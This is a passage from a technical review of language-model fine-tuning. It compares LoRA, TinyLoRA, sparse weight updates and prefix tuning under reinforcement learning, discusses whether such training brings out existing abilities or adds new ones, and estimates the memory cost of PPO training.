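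Together with the 32-bit measurements, this favours Verma's description. Nearly all the weights move slightly, and whether a subnetwork appears depends on the threshold the researcher sets for counting a weight as changed.

Tiny shifts in the weights can still have a large effect if they all push an output in the same direction. Suppose one output of a layer is a sum of 4,096 inputs, each either +1 or −1, multiplied by weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The output's typical size is 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28. If every weight moves by 0.0001, which is 0.5% of the standard deviation, up where its input is +1 and down where its input is −1, the output rises by 4,096 × 0.0001, or about 0.41. That is nearly a third of its typical size.

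For an unrelated input, the same shifts mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect is 0.0001 × √4,096, or about 0.006. A diffuse update can therefore greatly change the model's response to some inputs while barely changing its response to others.

### Training only some of the weights

If most weights hardly matter to the update, a developer might freeze them. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO and with PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps of a solution. After a normal full run, they noted which weights had changed. They then repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but updated only those weights.

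The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. On MATH-500, the PRIME model scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent after full training. The DPO model averaged 41.9 per cent over five tests, compared with 40.3 per cent after full training.

The weights also ended up close to those from full training. At the usual tolerance of 0.00001, 94 per cent matched for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME. All of them matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but this is weaker evidence, because most of the untrained model's weights would also match if full training moved them by less than 0.0001.

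The experiment shows that the updates hidden by rounding were not needed for these results. It does not save developers compute, because they have to finish a full run to learn which weights to train. It also did not include PPO. Only about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in a second run with a different random seed, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance, so a list from one run is only a rough guide to the next.

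Zhu and colleagues used the structure of each matrix to choose the weights without a full run. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output. The "principal" weights are those that are largest in the sum of the strongest patterns.

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results of the choices tested, although it had worked well for SFT. Training only small weights outside this group closely followed the path of full training. The weights a developer can safely freeze therefore depend on the training signal.

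### How LoRA works

LoRA limits an update in a different way. It lets every weight in a matrix change, but only in a few coordinated patterns. For a frozen weight matrix W, the layer uses

W′ = W + (α/r) AB

where A and B are trained, r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 8, then A has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and B has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. W has about 16.8 million, so the adapter is 256 times smaller.

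The layer multiplies a token's vector x by A, which reduces it to 8 numbers, then by B, which turns those into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and adds the result to xW. Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the added vector is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so the first step changes only B.

Suppose a rank-one adapter works on vectors of two numbers, where A is the column (0.1, 0.3), B is the row (1, 2), and scaling is left out. Multiplying the vector (1, 1) by A gives 0.4, and multiplying that by B gives the correction (0.4, 0.8). Multiplying (3, −1) by A gives zero, so that vector gets no correction. The correction is always a multiple of (1, 2), but its size and sign depend on the token's vector. The coordinated shift in the earlier example with 4,096 inputs is also a rank-one change, because it pairs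 one input pattern with one output.

A prefix works only through attention, while an adapter acts on every token that passes through its matrix. Adapters on the query and key matrices can rearrange attention within a layer, which a prefix can't do. Adapters can also change the feed-forward parts directly. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, point out that prefix methods do not directly adapt these parts, which researchers often suspect store much of a model's factual knowledge.

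After training, a developer can add AB to W once and discard the adapter. The result has the same size and form as a model trained in full. A developer can't merge a prefix into the weights this way, so the prefix's keys and values have to stay available for every input.

LoRA cannot reproduce a full update exactly because its own updates are low-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates from full reinforcement learning had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, even where most entries were zero. A sparse update can have full rank because rank doesn't depend only on how many entries change. For example, adding the same nonzero number to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes only 0.02 per cent of its entries, but the update has the full rank of 4,096.

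A weight update can have full rank even if most of its effect comes from a few strong patterns, because a very weak pattern adds as much to the rank as a strong one, and rounding adds many weak patterns. Experiments are needed to determine whether LoRA achieves the same results as full training.

### LoRA and full training on the same reward

In classic RLHF, LoRA came close to full training in both *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and OmAhire369's small GPT-2 project. There is little other evidence for this setting.

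The most careful comparison, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), uses verifiable rewards. Its experiments used a simpler relative of PPO that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for every rank and for full training, then compared the best results.

LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on grade-school math problems and the harder MATH dataset, even at rank one. A larger experiment with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on DeepMath, a dataset of about 103,000 harder problems, gave the same result. Progress during training was almost identical for full training and for adapters of different ranks. With both methods, the solutions grew longer and the models began to check their work and go back over mistakes.

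Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) report in *Tina* that their LoRA-trained models with 1.5 billion weights were competitive with other models made from the same base by reinforcement learning. Their best LoRA model solved 43.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems.

### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines had expected this result from an argument about information:

1. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer and receives one reward.
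2. The gradient for that answer is a direction, which depends only on the policy and the sampled tokens, multiplied by the advantage. Only the advantage contains information about what the reward favours.
3. If the reward is simply right or wrong, it provides at most one bit per answer.
4. An adapter with more capacity than the total number of bits can store everything that training provides.

The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama has about 3 million parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers.

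Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information. If a model gets a problem right 90 per cent of the time, the outcome carries only about 0.47 bits on average, and if the model always fails, the outcome carries none. Supervised text contains roughly one bit per token, so a 1,000-token example solution can contain about 1,000 bits, though much of that is wording the model doesn't need to memorise.

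A learned reward in RLHF is a graded score, so it can carry more than one bit. But even if a reward model could reliably distinguish 16 levels of quality, each score would carry only 4 bits, or about a million bits across the 256,000 answers sampled in InstructGPT's PPO stage. This count leaves out the pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed in, which provides a signal for every token.

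The training method, rather than the answers, limits the information to this level. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a short reflection on its completed attempt, then grades every token of a new attempt using the model's token probabilities with that reflection in the prompt. The amount of feedback then grows with the length of the answer, which weakens the argument for very small adapters.

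The argument also concerns only storage. It doesn't show that a particular set of parameters can produce the required change, or that training will find it. For example, Xu and colleagues' soft prompts fell well short of full training on the same kind of reward.

### TinyLoRA: training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an adapter can be. Even at rank one, ordinary LoRA needs thousands of numbers for each large matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, instead uses directions that are already in the frozen matrix:

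W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V hold the strongest patterns from the singular value decomposition of W. The main experiments kept two patterns, so each P is a fixed, random 2 by 2 matrix that mixes them. Training sets only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Several matrices can share the same numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95 per cent. These parameters affect many weight matrices, so training 13 of them changes more than 13 of the model's weights.

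Supervised training of equally small adapters reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, while training on a reward reinforces what helps. The supervised examples also came from outside the model, which may partly explain the difference.

They also trained on harder problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six mathematics tests. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper.

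| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 16 (3B) or 13 (7B) | 37.1 | 50.1 | Not reported |
| 252 (3B) or 196 (7B) | 45.0 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 129,024 (3B) or 100,352 (7B) | 46.9 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| Every weight | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

On the 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained model, training an adapter with 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of full training's gain, and one with 196 gave 87 per cent. On the smaller model, an adapter with 16 parameters gave less than a third. The mathematics model needed many more adapter parameters, and full training still did clearly better.

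On MATH-500 alone, training the 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-weight instruction-trained model 74 per cent of the gain from full training. Xu and colleagues got a slightly smaller share by training 163,840 numbers in soft prompts. The models and settings differed, but the results suggest that where trained numbers act can matter more than how many there are.

The most striking results may depend on the Qwen models. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The starting score also depends on the test set-up. The same 7-billion-weight model scored 76 per cent on GSM8K before training in one experiment and 88.2 per cent in the other, where training 13 numbers raised the score only to 91.8 per cent.

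In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the method beyond mathematics to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. Their compressed TinyLoRA models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy of models trained with ordinary LoRA. They trained a larger adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained the tiny one to imitate the resulting model token by token. In mathematics, this gave rewards about 10 per cent higher than training TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning. The results show that a tiny adapter can hold much of what reinforcement learning produces in these areas, but they don't show that the adapter could have learned this from the reward alone.

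Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning tends to avoid the strongest patterns in a matrix, and that training only the principal weights works badly. TinyLoRA also complicates these findings, because it changes the model entirely through two of its strongest patterns and still gets much of the gain. Updates that avoid the strongest patterns are evidently not the only ones that work.

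### Where full training still does better

Low-rank adapters fall short of full training most clearly in supervised training on a large dataset. In experiments at Thinking Machines, they learned as quickly as the full model at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. The researchers attributed this to the adapters running out of capacity. A reward usually carries much less information than supervised data, so this limit matters less in reinforcement learning.

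LoRA's performance also fell more than full training's when the researchers used larger batches (more examples per training step), and a higher rank did not help. They think this happens because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which responds to gradient steps differently from a single matrix. Both methods did best with smaller batches, so developers can often avoid the problem by using them.

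Adapters on only the attention matrices did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward matrices, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In one supervised comparison, this was true even though the attention adapters had more parameters (250 million, against 240 million). Many earlier experiments followed the original LoRA paper and adapted only attention, so they may have underestimated LoRA.

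A poorly chosen learning rate can have the same effect. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, so a comparison that uses one rate for both is likely to favour one of them. The same concern applies to part of ReasonCACHE's comparison between LoRA and prefixes. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA and its variants are more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, however, LoRA worked well over a wider range of rates than full training did.

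In the TinyLoRA results for a harder task, the 2024 AIME problems, full training brought the 7-billion-weight mathematics model to 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an adapter with about 100,000 numbers. The difference is three problems out of 30. Because the adapter was far smaller than an ordinary rank-one LoRA, the result shows a limit of very small adapters more than a limit of LoRA.

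### Forgetting, and the layers an adapter leaves alone

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy on the trained task through different solutions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* and found that their singular value decompositions have very different structures.

LoRA may preserve more of a model's pretrained knowledge than full fine-tuning does, and the review by He, Ye and colleagues cites several studies that found this. In instruction tuning, LoRA also changed the next-token probabilities less, with the changes concentrated in places such as the openings of sentences. These results come mostly from supervised training. Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at other tasks, as it did with InstructGPT, so using it does not by itself prevent forgetting.

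Verma's experiments used a verifiable reward and tested a 14-billion-weight model on AIME, allowing it to reason at length before answering. The model scored 45.8 per cent before training and 22.2 per cent after full reinforcement learning on mathematics. A version trained with LoRA scored 46.7 per cent, within the noise of the original score. These are averages over three or four test runs, and the drop after full training is much larger than the variation between runs. AIME is also mathematics, so training on one set of problems can damage a different way of working on similar ones, in this case reasoning at length.

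Verma links the loss to the embedding table and the output matrix, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. Full training changed both, though proportionally less than it changed the feed-forward and attention matrices. LoRA left both unchanged, but this was a choice of set-up, because a developer can put adapters on these matrices too.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The LoRA run on the 14-billion-weight model lasted 100 steps, half as many as the full run, and kept its frozen weights in a 4-bit format. LoRA may also have preserved the ability by changing the model less. Verma measured an update from full training about seven times as large as LoRA's, relative to the size of the weights, although the LoRA model in that comparison had 32 billion weights. Training all the weights except the embedding table and output matrix, for the same number of steps,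 would separate the effect of those layers from that of a smaller update.

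## Bringing out an existing ability compared with adding a new one

Training elicits an ability when it makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. It adds an ability when the trained model solves problems that the original model could not. Prompts and prefixes appear mostly to elicit existing abilities. Reinforcement learning on all the weights also elicits many existing abilities, and researchers disagree about how often it adds new ones.

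### A test and two borderline cases

The usual test is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 1 to 50 per cent. Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds, then rises only from 92 to almost 100 per cent. A large gain in pass@k at small k that nearly vanishes at large k is therefore a sign that training brought out an existing ability. If the original model still fails after hundreds of attempts and the trained model succeeds, the ability may be new.

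Repeated failure does not prove that a model is unable to produce a correct answer. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lucky guesses can cause the opposite error, making a model appear to have an ability it lacks. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore uses the term "effective" support, meaning that correct solutions turn up often enough to find within a realistic number of attempts. On this definition, whether an ability is new depends partly on how many attempts the researcher can make.

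New combinations of known skills are harder to classify. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on three-step problems, which the model solves one time in eight, raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the 20-step problem 36 per cent of the time. None of the steps is new, but the model now often solves a problem it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains many apparent new abilities this way.

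Qu suggests measuring before training how often the model produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each component skill on its own.

| | Complete solutions turn up | Complete solutions almost never turn up |
|---|---|---|
| The model has every component skill | Training can amplify existing solutions | The model has to learn to combine its skills |
| The model lacks some component skills | The test of skills is probably wrong | The model has to learn the missing skills |

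The boundaries are gradual, and they shift with the task, the training algorithm and the number of samples.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect prompts to elicit abilities instead of adding them:

1. Pretraining data comes from many different tasks, and the model is not told which task produced a given text.
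2. The lowest possible average loss belongs to a Bayesian predictor. It makes a separate prediction for each task and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the text so far.
3. A prompt is more text, so it changes the weights in this average but not the predictions being averaged.
4. A prompt can therefore single out one task from pretraining. It often cannot produce a chosen mixture of tasks, or a task substantially different from all of those in pretraining.

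To make the argument exact, suppose the pretraining data consists of flips from coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips of a coin, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip.

Suppose the target is a single coin with a bias of 0.2. The best prediction is always 0.2. A prefix of six flips with one head gives a prediction of 2/8, or 0.25, and six flips with no heads give 1/8, or 0.125. A prefix of 1,000 flips with 200 heads gives 0.2006, and later flips barely change it. A prompt with enough evidence can therefore select this coin.

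Suppose instead that the data is a mixture, where each new sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The best predictor starts at 0.5 and moves quickly towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the flips reveal which coin it is. The table shows the probability of heads that each predictor gives.

| Flips seen after the prefix | Best prediction for the mixture | No prefix | Prefix of 3 heads and 3 tails | Prefix of 200 heads and 800 tails |
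|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 heads and 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

The balanced prefix makes the predictions worse because it is evidence for a fair coin, not for a choice between two biased ones. Any prefix with h heads and t tails multiplies the weight on each bias b by b^h(1 − b)^t. This function has only one peak, at the share of heads in the prefix. If the weights start out equal, no sequence of flips can create the two peaks that the mixture needs.

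### The coin experiment

Genewein and colleagues tested this on a transformer with one attention layer and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias. They then adapted them to each target with 256,000 sequences of 50 flips, and measured how much worse the predictions were than those of someone who knew the coin's bias.

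For the single coin, a soft prompt of six trained vectors made both networks optimal. None of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips worked as well. These vectors can put the network into internal states that no short sequence of flips would produce, so they carry more information about the coin.

For the two-coin mixture, a six-vector soft prompt improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, and a 25-vector prompt did not either. Full fine-tuning and rank-four LoRA on the transformer both succeeded. Every method learned from examples of the target, so the soft prompt did not fail for lack of data.

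The theory strictly covers only prompts made of ordinary tokens. Soft prompts are inputs that did not occur in pretraining, and Genewein and colleagues say the limits of soft prompts are unclear. In one of their experiments, a soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to optimal on the two-coin mixture, even though the network had learned no tasks for a prompt to select. Its predictions soon deteriorated on sequences longer than those used for tuning. Genewein and colleagues did not test prefix tuning with separately trained keys and values, which can do more than a soft prompt.

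A richer set of pretraining tasks would also weaken the limit. If pretraining already included mixtures of two coins, a prompt could select one of them. In an artificial example, the predictor treats its prompt as a program that specifies the mixture, so a prompt can produce any mixture a program can describe. A language model that follows the instruction "the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8" may be closer to this case than to the coin experiment.

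Genewein and colleagues warn that real models have limited data and capacity, are trained imperfectly and receive unfamiliar inputs, so the Bayesian account cannot explain everything these models do in context. They add that it may be hard to say which tasks are substantially new for a frontier model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its pretraining covered. A coin bias that did not occur in training would not count as a new task, because the model has learned about coins of every bias. The experiment supports the distinction between selecting an existing ability and adding a new one, and is consistent with the failure of Petrov and colleagues' prefixes on new tasks, but it does not show where the boundary between the two lies for a large language model.

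### Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly reweights

Full-weight training has no comparable restriction, since it can change the predictions themselves. But Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly makes a model's existing solutions more likely (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them.

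In one set of experiments, they trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives percentage scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
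| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

PPO more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on both tests but left pass@256 almost unchanged. With GRPO, pass@256 fell clearly only after longer training. These results are strong evidence that training brought out an existing ability, but they support a weaker claim about shrinking ability than the headline comparison suggests.

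Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, where lucky guesses are very unlikely, the original model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Researchers read the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems to rule out guessing. Of the 25 hard GSM8K problems that the original model got right at least once, 24 had at least one valid solution. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

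Other studies found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model, always picking the most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 random samples, the original model solved all 29. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, although longer training also improved reasoning modestly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that more problems lost a verified solution than gained one after training, across the models and tests they examined.

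Reweighting would also explain why small interventions on a frozen model, such as the 32-token openings of Rocha Filho and colleagues, can help so much. When Xu and colleagues put written strategies in front of mathematics problems, the improvement shrank as the number of attempts grew, as expected if the strategies bring out an ability the model already has.

### What a falling pass@k can hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that pass@256 can fall even while a model gains abilities. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, the success rate is probably around 1/8. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied,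 which lowers the chance of solving other problems.

A 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 mathematics model had failed some problems in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. Chance probably explains part of this change. A model with a success rate of 1 in 500 on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time, so a second test of the same model would also show some problems gained and others lost.

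In a more direct experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer is wrong, so they gave each one a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. Training made those answers less likely, which left more probability for others, including correct ones. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the difficult tests, whereas training on problems the model already solved lowered it.

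They used this result to develop a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was 53.3 per cent (16 of 30 problems) for the original model, 46.7 per cent (14) after GRPO and 63.3 per cent (19) with their method. On the other three tests, their method scored within half a point of the original model. It clearly prevents most of the loss, but the evidence that it adds abilities is weaker. All of these experiments used models of about 7 billion weights and one training set.

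*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviours built from scratch. This finding shows that the model's processing changed, but not that the original model was unable to solve the same problems by other means.

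### Learning to combine known skills

Artificial tasks make it easier to tell new abilities from ones the model already had but rarely showed, because researchers know what the model learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of text. After reinforcement learning, the model could apply one function to the result of another, in combinations it had not seen. The skill extended to longer chains and carried over to a different task where the model knew only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

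Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less favourable result. Their model did arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, which were given new names, and results wrapped around after 10. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. SFT taught the model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random. SFT used problems of two to five steps, and GRPO then used problems of six to nine steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the longer problems.

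| Strategy taught by SFT | Find the result: before GRPO | Find the result: after GRPO | Find the start: before GRPO | Find the start: after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backwards | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Either, at random | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the backward strategy on the problems that strategy suited, and the model with both strategies learned when to use each. The other two models, which each had only one strategy, did not learn the other. On problems their strategy did not suit, they scored close to the 9 per cent expected from guessing among 11 answers, so most of their rewards for those problems probably came from luck.

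Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains in which each part needed the answer to the previous one. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when SFT had included two-part chains, but it brought no improvement when SFT had covered only the separate skills. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Their experiments trained a LoRA adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights, so they do not directly show what full training would have done.

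Qu's experiments suggest that both results can be right, depending on whether the model ever combines its skills by chance. In tests with three small language models, some carried out every component skill reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they produced no complete solutions to reward during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills made complete solutions appear occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

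The choice of training problems affects this chance. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematical skills separately rarely helped with problems that combined them. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained on pairs of problems where the second problem depends on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-weight model reached 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

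Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer the clearest case of a new ability in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts.

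For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can go from "bae" to "a" in one step, although pretraining included only the separate rules. Such shortcuts became common midway through training and eventually outnumbered single-rule steps. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the original model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems within 16 attempts.

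Supervised training on the model's own successful answers improved faster at first, then stalled. It also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. Supervised training trains the model to copy each successful answer in full, including any useless or wrong steps. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so steps that are more common in failures become less likely.

The shortcuts are compressed sequences of known rules, and the original model failed partly because of the 256-token limit. With more tokens, it might have reached some of the answers one rule at a time. Training therefore gave the model a procedure it did not use before, but not necessarily the ability to solve a kind of problem it could not have solved in principle. In another experiment, a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights learned valid shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts,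 it found solutions that the same model rarely found in 1,024 before this training.

### What the weights could represent and what sampling finds

Two limits can keep a model from gaining an ability. Under an expressive limit, no setting of the trained parameters would produce the behaviour. Under an exploratory limit, a suitable setting exists, but training on the model's own samples never reaches it.

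Training on correct solutions from elsewhere helps show whether a model is limited by what its weights can represent or by its failure to find solutions, because it no longer has to find them itself. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning with a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The second version beat the original model at every number of attempts tested. The weights could therefore represent solutions that the original model rarely or never found, but reinforcement learning had not taught the model to produce them. The two runs also used different training data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of exploration alone.

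In the coin experiment, by contrast, the soft prompts were trained on examples of the target and still fell short. This suggests a limit on what a soft prompt can make the model do, although a suitable prompt may exist that training failed to find.

| Parameters that training may change | Learning from example answers | Learning from a reward for the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | Mainly limited by the examples and by how well training works | Mainly limited by exploration |
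| A prefix on a frozen model | Limited by what the frozen model can do with a prefix | Limited by both |

Yue and colleagues attribute the limit on exploration to the enormous number of possible texts. A pretrained model is useful because it mostly writes sensible answers, but this also keeps it close to the kinds of solution it learned in pretraining. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

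Drawing more samples per problem can raise this limit. A solution with a probability of 1 in 500 has a 3 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, and a 64 per cent chance in 512. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With 16 samples per problem, the model's performance stagnated and then declined, while with 512 it improved further. Both runs could train the same weights, so the plateau was not caused by a limit on what those weights could express.

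The model in that experiment came from ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL reported that some problems became solvable that the original model had failed under extensive sampling. But Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on. The results may differ because of the variety of problems, the number of samples or the length of training. When Yue and colleagues increased the samples per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 rose, but the original model still scored higher.

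### How far these results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and some used much smaller networks trained on artificial tasks. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the reinforcement learning methods of early 2025. They suggested that larger training runs, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Developers of frontier models have since had strong reasons to pursue all three, so a result from a 7-billion-weight model trained on a few thousand mathematics problems does not show whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to the systems of late 2026.

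Outsiders can rarely run the same test on those systems, because it requires many samples from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies seldom release that version. Developers also mix supervised training, reinforcement learning and training on the outputs of other models, so even a clear gain over the pretrained model would not show which stage produced it.

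## Cost, storage and reversal: what each method leaves behind

Full PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 252 GB of memory before it processes any text, and it produces a new 14 GB model. Training a prefix or an adapter needs much less memory and produces a small file that works only with the frozen base model. Whoever runs the base model can easily remove the change by leaving that file out, deliberately or by accident.

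### Memory for the four networks

The usual estimate of training memory comes from *ZeRO* (2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. Each trained weight takes 16 bytes: two for its 16-bit value, two for the gradient, four for a 32-bit master copy and eight for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser uses. A frozen weight takes only the two bytes for its 16-bit value.

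PPO trains two of its four networks. If each has 7 billion weights, the memory in GB is:

| Network | 16-bit weights | Gradients | Master copy | Adam's averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 14 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| Value model | 14 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| Reference model | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Reward model | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| All four | 56 | 28 | 56 | 112 | 252 |

A GPU with 80 GB of memory cannot hold even the policy's share of the training memory, so developers split the work across several GPUs. GRPO with a verifiable reward needs no value model or reward model, which reduces the total to 126 GB, or 112 GB without a KL penalty.

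A 20-position prefix for a model of this size has about 5.2 million numbers, which take 84 MB at 16 bytes each. If a separate network generates the prefix during training, that network's roughly 134 million weights take another 2.1 GB until training ends.

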